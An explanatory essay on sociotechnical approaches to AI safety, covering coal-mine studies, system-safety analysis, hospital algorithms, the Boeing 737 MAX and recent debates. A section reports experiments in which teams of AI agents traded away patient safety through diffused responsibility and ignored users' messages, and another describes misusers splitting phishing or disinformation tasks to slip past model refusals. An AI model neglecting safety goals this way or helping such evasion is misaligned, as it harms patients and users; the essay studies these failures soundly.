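# Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety: can societal values be preserved without halting technological progress?

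## What is a sociotechnical approach to AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI model pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. A sociotechnical approach holds that safety depends not only on the model but also on the people who use it, the companies that build and sell it, the incentives those companies face and the laws that bind them. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model that did well in testing. Patients may still be harmed because tired staff stop checking its answers, or because nobody has the job of reporting its mistakes, and retraining the model may fix neither problem.

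A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. Researchers coined the term around 1950 while studying British coal mines.

### Origins in the coal mines

The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body with roots in psychiatry, began its mining studies in 1949. Britain had just nationalised the coal industry and needed cheap coal to rebuild. The mines were adding machinery, but productivity was not keeping up, as Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent.

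In *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951), Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Institute, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, examined how the new way of mining had affected miners' work groups. Miners had previously dug coal by hand in small teams, each of which did the whole job. Under the longwall method, a much larger crew used machinery to work one very long coal face in a cycle spread over three shifts. Each man now had a single task, and supervisors took over the coordination that the small teams had done themselves.

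Bamforth had also seen an alternative at his old pit in Yorkshire, where miners in the Haighmoor seam had brought back self-managing groups while using modern equipment. They swapped jobs and shifts among themselves. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high. The regional coal board, which was tightening managerial control, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the 1951 paper.

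Better numbers came later from Durham. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from a 1963 book, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall crews at neighbouring pits who worked the same seam with the same cutting technology. The "conventional" crew of 38 worked in 14 groups, each paid separately. The "composite" crew of 41 shared its earnings equally, rotated jobs, and started the next task as soon as it finished one.

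| | Conventional crew | Composite crew |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts lost to absence, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Production cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Pay explains much of the gap. Conventional cuttermen earned by the yard, so they lost nothing by leaving behind coal that the fillers then had to dig out. The fillers earned by the ton and cared little about how their roof supports would hamper the men who came after them. The crew spent about a quarter of its time at the face on extra work that one group had made for another, although making it was not part of anyone's job. This extra work was an emergent property, which is a property of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and cannot be found by examining any one part.

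The comparison covers only two crews, the most extreme cases in the study, and the 67 percent figure is not adjusted for the conventional face's worse haulage. But Trist also reports a Durham comparison between faces that matched in conditions, equipment and personnel and differed only in how the men organised the work. Output was 25 percent higher under the composite system, and accidents, sickness and absence fell by half.

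The Tavistock researchers concluded that designers have to work on the social and technical sides together. Engineers of the time designed whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, and managers then tried to make up for the harm to workers with better pay or better "human relations". Neither remedy changed the structure of the jobs, which was the source of the problem. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, describes the movement's aim as "the joint optimization of the social and technical systems", with equal weight for each wherever possible. She adds the democratic principle that the people who will use a new system should help decide how it affects their working lives.

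Good results did not make the method spread. The National Coal Board never disputed the Durham findings, but it needed to close pits and protect a national mechanisation agreement. Many European firms took up sociotechnical design in the 1970s, but most later dropped it. Mumford blames the harsher economy of the 1980s and 1990s, when firms downsized and cut costs. At a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, weavers had organised themselves into groups with great success. When Trist asked a union leader there why other mills had not copied them, the leader said the other owners did not want to share power.

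### From mines to machine learning

Researchers brought the idea to AI by several routes, including science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024), credit the Dutch scholar Wiebe Bijker and his collaborators with reviving the term "sociotechnical" in that field. Bijker asked why some early bicycle designs survived and others did not, and found that ideas about how women and young men ought to behave had mattered as well as the mechanics. If social expectations shape a design, the product will probably suit some people's values better than others', and many scholars in this tradition deny that any technology is neutral.

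The sociotechnical approach also grew out of fairness research. In the 2010s computer scientists and journalists found bias in image recognition and in software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers responded with mathematical definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups. Some of these definitions cannot all hold at once, as Andrus, Dean and colleagues note in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), so choosing between them is a moral question, which mathematics cannot settle. Andrew Selbst and colleagues listed five "traps" for people who try to make a model fair in isolation. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises them as ignoring the setting in which people will use the model, oversimplifying an idea like fairness, overlooking how a new tool changes the institution that adopts it, relying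 too heavily on formal mathematics, and assuming that a technical solution always exists.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that reliable or "responsibly designed" components are not enough to establish that a whole AI system is safe. The AUC in the title is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories. The paper draws on decades of research on industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Its methods come from system safety, the branch of engineering that prevents accidents by controlling interactions across a whole system, including its management.

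These communities talked little to one another. Andrus and colleagues found that each had formed around a different fear: extinction for AI safety researchers, inequality for fairness researchers, and accidents for engineers building robots and vehicles that work alongside people. Fairness researchers engaged most with social science. AI safety researchers, in this account, mostly limited their thinking about society to catastrophes that threaten human survival.

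### The argument since 2023

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, challenged that division in *AI safety on whose terms?*. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future. That is a strong claim for a short opinion piece to support, but it does not mean that technical work is useless. At a Stanford workshop he helped to organise that November, Lazar argued for combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

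*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a workshop that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. At the workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang, which is a standard reason for worrying about alignment. Suppose a person cares about several independent things but can measure only some of them, and so gives an AI system a goal that counts only those. Under mild assumptions, a system that pursues this goal hard enough will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off, because it keeps sacrificing what the goal omits for further gains in what the goal counts. Hadfield-Menell applied the same proof to a case where each of the things is what a different person cares about. Anyone whose concerns the goal omits then ends up worse off than before, rather than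 just missing out on the benefits.

So a result from technical AI safety is also an argument for including more people. Members of the audience pointed out that it is less clear how far the result applies to real systems, because the proof assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another. Often they are not. For example, a news feed that gives one group accurate reporting probably helps others too, and the conclusion may not follow when interests overlap in this way.

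The workshop participants also did not settle what "alignment" means. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist, objected that there is no single set of human desires for a model to match. Mark Riedl, who works on AI and storytelling, suggested matching models to the norms of whichever community uses them, and the audience asked who in the community would decide what those norms are.

The longer *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) raises some of the same concerns. It grew mostly out of conversations at another 2023 workshop, in Berkeley. Of its fifteen proposals, seven concern governance, including legal liability and support for whistleblowers; five concern understanding AI systems; and three concern social effects such as polarisation. Even the technical proposals have a social side. For example, Curtis and colleagues think research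 on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, should include tests of whether the explanations help people to predict and steer the model. They left out ideas that needed no new research, including new public institutions and changes to how companies are structured. The coal studies suggest that those may be the changes that matter most and meet the most resistance.

### Three uses of the word

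"Sociotechnical" has different meanings in these writings. Sometimes it refers to a claim that harm and safety result from technology and social arrangements acting together. Sometimes it refers to a method of analysis. For example, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute advises policymakers to begin with a "sociotechnical system map" of the technical and organisational parts behind a particular harm. And sometimes it refers to a demand that the people whom a technology affects have a say in decisions about it.

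A person can accept the claim about causes and reject the demand. The coal board did not dispute the evidence that work organisation affected output, but it still did not want to let miners organise themselves. Evidence like that from Durham can support or undermine a causal claim, and a method is useful if it finds problems that other methods miss, but the demand also needs a moral premise. Curtis and colleagues argue that justice requires giving a voice to people whose lives a technology shapes. They support this premise with the factual claim that members of a group often know best how a technology will affect them.

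Writers can easily slip between the uses of "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf complain that policymakers often leave the word undefined, and insist that it describes an empirical method and is not a synonym for "ethical". Yet they also write that the perspective widens developers' responsibility for what happens after release. They may well be right, but showing that a developer's choices contributed to a harm does not by itself settle how much blame the developer deserves.

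Research on sociotechnical alignment can be vague about its goals. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on the social desirability of AI behaviour, published between 2022 and 2025 and drawn from a large archive of research on language and computing. Annotators labelled each paper with the behaviour it was trying to produce, and the most common label was "underspecified". A separate sorting by topic put 75 papers in groups that treat alignment as fitting a model to people's recorded preferences, usually without saying which values lie behind them. Only 66 fell into the groups on values, morality or culture. The labels came from titles and abstracts, so some papers may be clearer in the body, although the reviewers found similar gaps when they read a selection closely. Because the reviewers also decided which papers counted as sociotechnical,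 their finding is better evidence that researchers leave their goals vague than that they misuse the word "sociotechnical".

Dönmez and Falenska distinguish values, which are broad aims such as equality, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a particular setting, such as disclosing one's sources. For policy purposes, societal values are what a society considers worth protecting, together with the procedures it uses to debate and revise those commitments. The definition includes these procedures because values change, and a technology could leave every current value in place while making it harder for people to reconsider them.

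### What "progress" and "halting" can mean

Whether a society can preserve its values without halting technological progress depends on what progress means. It can mean more capable models, wider adoption of existing models, or benefits that reach people. One can happen without the others. In the late 1940s, British mines had more and better machines but did not achieve the expected output. The composite crews later produced more coal with the same cutting technology and lost fewer shifts to injury. Similarly, an AI company can release a more capable model that few people use, and a hospital can adopt a model that does not improve patients' health.

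Interventions also take different forms. Halting a technology means stopping it with no plan to resume. Pausing means temporarily stopping a defined kind of development. Pacing means limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) can grow, so that safeguards can catch up while development continues. Steering means changing what developers build, or how people use it, without limiting the overall speed of development.

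Much of the disagreement about "stopping AI" comes from failing to distinguish between the growth of AI capabilities, the adoption of AI, and the benefits that reach people. A pause in training frontier models would interrupt the growth of capabilities, but hospitals and firms could keep adopting existing models. A ban on police use of facial recognition would halt one application, but research on the underlying technology could continue. Either policy might increase or reduce the benefits that reach people, depending on what harm it prevents and what useful work it delays.

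Steering seems to require the least sacrifice, and the Haighmoor miners are a fair example, since they kept the new equipment and changed the organisation around it. But they could do so only because the area manager was willing. The board above him wanted full mechanisation quickly and saw more independence for the miners as an obstacle.

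## How can harm arise when an AI model works as designed?

Accidents can come about in the same way as the extra work at the Durham coal face, where each group of men was only doing its own job. People and machines sometimes do exactly what their designers intended and still cause a disaster together. Engineers in system safety draw a conclusion about testing from this, and it applies to AI models as much as to valves:

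1. An accident can happen although every component meets its specification.
2. Safety therefore depends on how the components interact as well as on how good each one is, which makes it an emergent property.
3. A test of one component leaves out most of its interactions with the rest of the system.
4. So a test of one component, such as an AI model, cannot establish that the system is safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has collected many accidents in which the parts worked as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. Sensors on its legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above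 the surface. In a milder case, rental cars on ferries in Washington state had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and nobody could unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting it when a reaction that everyone believed impossible began to produce gas. An automatic device closed the exhaust line to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. According to Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, every safety device worked as designed. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst in the reactor did not react with the fluid used to heat it, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the test.

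In system safety, a component fails when it departs from its specification. By this definition, the lander's software did not fail, even though it switched off the engines in mid-air. The definition is useful in practice because making the software follow its specification more reliably would not have saved the lander.

Leveson and Thomas accept that engineers can study components separately if each behaves the same alone as in the whole and no feedback loops connect them. For example, engineers can weigh the parts of an aircraft one by one and add up the results. An AI model in use rarely meets these conditions, because people respond to its output in ways that change the data it receives. Testing the model can still reveal danger, and *Unsafe at any AUC* treats such tests as necessary. That paper also dismisses questions about risk from future AI systems, but this does not follow from the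 argument above and belongs to a separate dispute about loss of control.

### Safety as control

Older methods of safety analysis look for a chain of failures, which engineers then try to break with backup parts and barriers. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) proposed a different model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, organisation or program that acts on a process to achieve a goal, such as a pilot, an autopilot, a plant manager or a regulator. To act safely, a controller needs feedback, which it uses to form a picture of the state of the process. If that picture is wrong, a sensible decision can be dangerous. The operators at Moerdijk added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly.

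STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this model into a four-step procedure. For example, a hospital buys software to warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The vendor's model calculates a score from each patient's electronic record, and the software alerts the clinician if the score passes a threshold.

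The analysts first list losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Death from sepsis is an obvious one, and patients might add serious side effects from unnecessary drugs. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. One hazard here is that a patient with sepsis goes without treatment for longer than, say, an hour. Another is that a patient without sepsis gets risky treatment. A hazard describes the whole system, so a case missed by the model is only a possible cause of one. If a nurse spots the illness anyway, the patient still gets treatment in time. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as that every patient with sepsis must get treatment within the hour. This constraint does not mention software, so the hospital could also meet it by hiring more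 nurses.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who acts on whom and what information comes back.

| Who acts | What they do | Feedback they need | How the loop can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, on the hospital | Supplies the model, a suggested threshold and updates | The model's accuracy at this hospital | The hospital never measures it, or has no way to report it |
| Hospital, on the clinician | Sets the threshold, the staffing and the rules for responding | Missed cases and ignored alerts | The software logs every alert, but nobody counts septic patients who set off none |
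| Clinician, on the patient | Starts, delays or ends treatment | Symptoms, test results and the alert | The alert comes late, or gets lost among false ones |

In the third step, the analysts ask how each action could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways. For example, a clinician might not start treatment when the patient has sepsis, might start it when the patient does not, might start it too late, or might end it too soon. The analysts ask the same questions about the hospital and the vendor. They always record the context, because an action such as raising the alert threshold to spare busy staff may be safe on a ward where nurses check patients often and unsafe on one where they do not.

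The final step is to work out why someone would take the unsafe action. Suppose a clinician does not treat a patient who has sepsis. Perhaps the model issued no alert, and she took that as reassurance. Perhaps it did issue one, but she ignored it after dismissing ten false alerts that shift. Two colleagues may both have seen the alert and each assumed the other would respond. Or the score may have risen only after staff began to suspect sepsis and ordered tests, because the model used those orders as inputs. The model could be meeting its specification in each case.

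Successful treatment can also make the feedback on a model misleading. If early antibiotics stop an infection from becoming sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the patient's record. A vendor that retrains the model on such records could make it less likely to flag similar patients. Analysts turn scenarios like these into requirements. For example, the hospital might have to name one person to answer each alert and review sepsis cases that triggered no alert.

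Good evidence that STPA outperforms older methods is scarce. Leveson says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that many of the published ones are poor. She considers one comparison, at a fertiliser plant, the most useful so far. Before the plant opened, a team of experts had applied HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry. They recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the flaw with less than half the people and half the time. However, the comparison covers only one plant, and the report comes from Leveson, who invented STPA.

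STPA also produces a list of requirements but no estimate of the remaining risk, and a regulator may need that estimate. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) tried to fill this gap. The usual formula for risk lists possible accidents with their likelihoods and consequences. They multiply it by a number between 0 and 2 for how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together, with values above 1 meaning more risk. They illustrated this with a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen but offered no data, and it is not obvious that one number could capture both operator fatigue and a badly written contract.

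### Two algorithms in American hospitals

The sepsis example has a real counterpart in a model developed by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, and used by hundreds of US hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning that a random patient with sepsis had a 63 percent chance of getting a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would give 50 percent. The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct, which is about seven false alarms for each correct one. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes this performance as less accurate than earlier reports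 had suggested. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

The sepsis model in the Michigan study performed poorly, so the result does not clearly show harm from a model that works. The systemic problem is that so many hospitals relied on the model without discovering how weak it was. Health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

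That study evaluated the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data. Across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Even so, there were a great many alerts, and most were still false. Suppose 5 patients in 100 have sepsis, and a good model catches 4 of them while wrongly flagging 15 of the other 95. Only 4 of its 19 alerts are right. The AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how rare the illness is. The model had improved a great deal by the usual measure, but hospitals still had to decide who would answer the alerts and which to silence. Both studies measured predictions rather than deaths, so we can't tell from them how many patients came to harm.

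*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how a working model can cause harm. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But less money has been spent on Black patients in the United States than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. In records from a large academic hospital, Black patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

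The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups, so testing its accuracy at that task would not have revealed the problem. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the algorithm's developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice to predict cost had hidden it. Finding the fault required knowledge of American society, but the remedy was largely technical. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to retrain the algorithm to predict health as well as cost, the measured bias fell by 84 percent.

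### Commercial pressure and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case explains more than either hospital case about why the people in charge missed the danger, because investigators traced the causes to the company and its regulator. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In each crash the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

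A component did fail, but the design let MCAS control the aircraft based on one faulty sensor, and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In STAMP's terms, their mental model of the aircraft was missing a controller.

Boeing had commercial reasons not to describe MCAS as a significant new system. It was competing with a new Airbus, and airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training. Describing MCAS as significant would have made that requirement more likely. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that Boeing instead argued to the regulator that the system's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence. But the 737 version differed in important ways, including that it did not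 compare two sensors as the tanker's version did.

The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to correct for this pressure, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Its feedback about the aircraft came largely from the company it was meant to control. This happened in an industry with an exceptional safety record. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet for well over a year.

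*Unsafe at any AUC* finds similar pressures in other disasters and warns that AI companies share them. One pressure is constant rush. The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and later lost the submarine. Another is a dislike of bad news. When a stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt Silicon Valley Bank, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. The paper compares these cases with AI companies that reward product launches and give safety reviewers no power to stop them.

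Organisations can also push responsibility down to whoever is closest to the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a car that usually needed no help. People are bad at this kind of monitoring because their attention drifts when they are not in control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone". The clinician who dismisses an alert that turns out to matter could easily be blamed too.

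These cases are persuasive evidence of what went wrong in each disaster, but weaker evidence of how often the same pressures lead to one, because a collection of disasters leaves out the many organisations that rush and dislike bad news without causing any deaths. The paper also acknowledges that its remedies are hard to carry out. It recommends that companies employ critics to look for ways a system could fail, but cites experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect because colleagues treated the role as a formality. Critics also need enough authority to stop a launch. In 1986, engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, and NASA launched it anyway.

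### When the components are AI agents

Companies increasingly give work to AI agents, language models that can use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Agents can work in teams, so some of the organisational problems above may also arise among agents. Researchers can rerun a team of agents dozens of times with one thing changed, which they can't do with a company like Boeing.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. One job was to build a sepsis classifier from 400 synthetic patient records. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no classifier could do both, and the agents had to choose how much of each goal to give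 up.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' classifiers caught a share of septic patients 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' classifiers did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second job, building a news recommender that balanced readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave, and so is testing the team on a different job.

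The researchers explain the gap mainly by diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Leveson and Thomas warn of the same problem when several controllers share a process. The coders mostly stayed within their own parts of the program. They ran the whole classifier on real data less often, and when they noticed missed cases, they were less likely to fix them. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis job but only 16 percent in the news job, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the figures do not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

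Group chat, having agents review one another's code, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety were not reliable remedies. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Averaged over the five models, the share of septic patients caught was 32 percentage points higher with this combination than with an ordinary team, and 24 points higher with a single agent than with an ordinary team. The combination was less successful on the news job, where one model still fell 8 points short of the single agent. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped similarly.

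"Safety" is defined narrowly here. A classifier that treats everybody gets a perfect safety score, even though this costs $4,000 a patient. Part of the gap therefore comes from different choices about an impossible trade-off, and the researchers assume that the single agent's choice is right.

The agents in that experiment at least shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but drew on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and, in each one, compared a team of separate agents with one coordinator that served everybody. They tested up to five models from three developers. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message one another.

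| What the agents shared | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of code merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority |
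| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Stricter instructions on booking |
| A group food order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

The causes also differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, agents for urgent patients tended to accept a later date or a place on a waiting list when they should have displaced a routine appointment. In the group orders, the user's request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

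A remedy that works for one of these problems may be useless for another. Appointing a lead greatly improved the use of the computing budget. In group orders with Opus 5, however, when only a lead could check out, 47 percent of previously failed attempts succeeded, hardly more than the 45 percent that succeeded when just tried again. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised that to 73 percent. At the clinic, better instructions raised the team's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's 84 percent. This suggests that separate agents don't necessarily do worse, and that poor procedures caused some of the loss.

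*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of interaction more clearly. Groups of nine agents sent requests to two services, and a group completed every job only if enough agents chose each service. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and in others they saw different numbers, though the full set of numbers was the same across the experiment. For two of the models, the rate at which agents chose each service was almost the same in both kinds of group, yet groups whose members saw different numbers completed more jobs. Checking the 216 decisions one at a time would have revealed almost nothing to explain the difference.

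These experiments are good evidence that interaction can cause a loss even when each agent is competent and has benign goals. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens outside the laboratory. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and set goals that could not all be met, whereas a real client might relax one if asked. Paliskara and colleagues used language models to write their scenarios and to judge whether agents had made things up, without checking those judgments against human ones. In a real clinic, a receptionist might notice that an urgent patient had no appointment. But the simulations may also understate the danger, because real deployments mix models from different companies, run for months and attract people who want to exploit them.

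The remedies are even harder to transfer. A company that runs its own team of agents can appoint a safety lead. But agents that belong to different people may interact in a booking system or a shared codebase where nobody has the authority to appoint one, and Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that a lead will exist.

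## Does a sociotechnical approach make technical alignment unnecessary?

Appointing a safety lead helps a team of agents only if the agents do what the lead asks. Whether such arrangements could replace work on the models themselves depends on which of two theses is true. The weak thesis is that a well-behaved model is not enough for safety, because people can still misuse it or rely on it too much. The strong thesis is that safety is not a property of models at all, so research on making models behave well is misdirected.

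Accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander support the weak thesis, but they don't imply that component quality is unimportant.

### Why a well-behaved model is not enough

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has long worked on the risk of human extinction, argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. For example, if researchers learn to make models reliably obey their users, a user could ask a coding assistant to help build a more dangerous AI system. Companies also want obedient models because customers will pay for them and the companies' own programmers can use them to work faster. Critch therefore thinks that progress on alignment almost always speeds up AI development as a whole. He asks researchers to work out how particular companies and governments are likely to use their results, but he does not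 tell them to stop.

This argument doesn't show how large the effect is. Someone could accept everything Critch says and still expect research on obedience to do more good than harm, if they think AI systems with badly specified goals are much more dangerous than obedient systems in the wrong hands. So he has shown that alignment research isn't certain to help, but it may still be likely to.

Even if researchers find a safe technique, companies may not use it if it slows them down. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk to other AI safety researchers, Krueger (2023) gave the example of keeping people in charge of decisions. A team may take weeks to discuss results and choose what to do next, while an AI system could decide in a fraction of a second. A company that waits for its staff loses nearly all of that speed, and its competitors might not wait.

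Krueger's other reason is that protection from extinction is a common good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. He imagines a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Many people would accept that risk to their own lives for a fortune. But with about eight billion people alive, the system would cause 8,000 expected deaths, and almost all of that harm would fall on people other than the developer. Competing companies will therefore spend too little on this kind of safety.

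Better alignment can make things worse for a while, in what Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned model, because it is not much use. As alignment improves, the model becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy. Even perfect alignment would not settle whom the model serves. If models made every user vastly more capable, people could exploit flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. If models served only their developer, the developer would gain enormous power.

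These thought experiments don't show how much companies actually underspend. The incentive problem also varies with the harm. A company whose model injures its own customers may lose sales or face lawsuits, so it has some reason to prevent such injuries. It has much less reason to prevent harm to strangers, or a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

### The case against relying on models

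The title of an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI safety is not a model property*, could serve as a slogan for the strong thesis. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. Because the malicious part is on the linked web page, which is not shown to the model that writes the email, the model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

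Disinformation raises the same difficulty. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Companies that host models can also review an account's history, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's purpose than one does.

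The argument is narrower than the title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is mainly about misuse, that it applies less strongly to accidents, and that aligning models is not useless. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make regardless of the user's intent. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent. They withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented, but they still considered a blanket refusal to produce nudes worthwhile.

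That correction turns a claim about what models cannot do into a comparison of what society loses when they refuse different requests. Society would lose little if models refused every request for a nude image, but a great deal if they refused every request for an email. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which takes skill.

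The phishing example also depends on the model supplying only text. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and uses the stolen passwords has most of the context that a model writing only the email lacks, so it could recognise the crime and refuse. An attacker might split the job among several accounts to prevent this, and email scanners would still be necessary.

System safety offers a more general argument. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responded to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed risks and technical remedies. He objects that the report equates safety with the reliability of a model's output. High reliability is not sufficient for safety, because an accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. It is not necessary either. Weather models make mistakes, but flying is still safe because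 pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe adds that safety requirements come from the setting in which people use a model. Developers of a model meant for every setting cannot know those requirements in advance, so he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He prefers simpler, purpose-built models for many safety-critical jobs.

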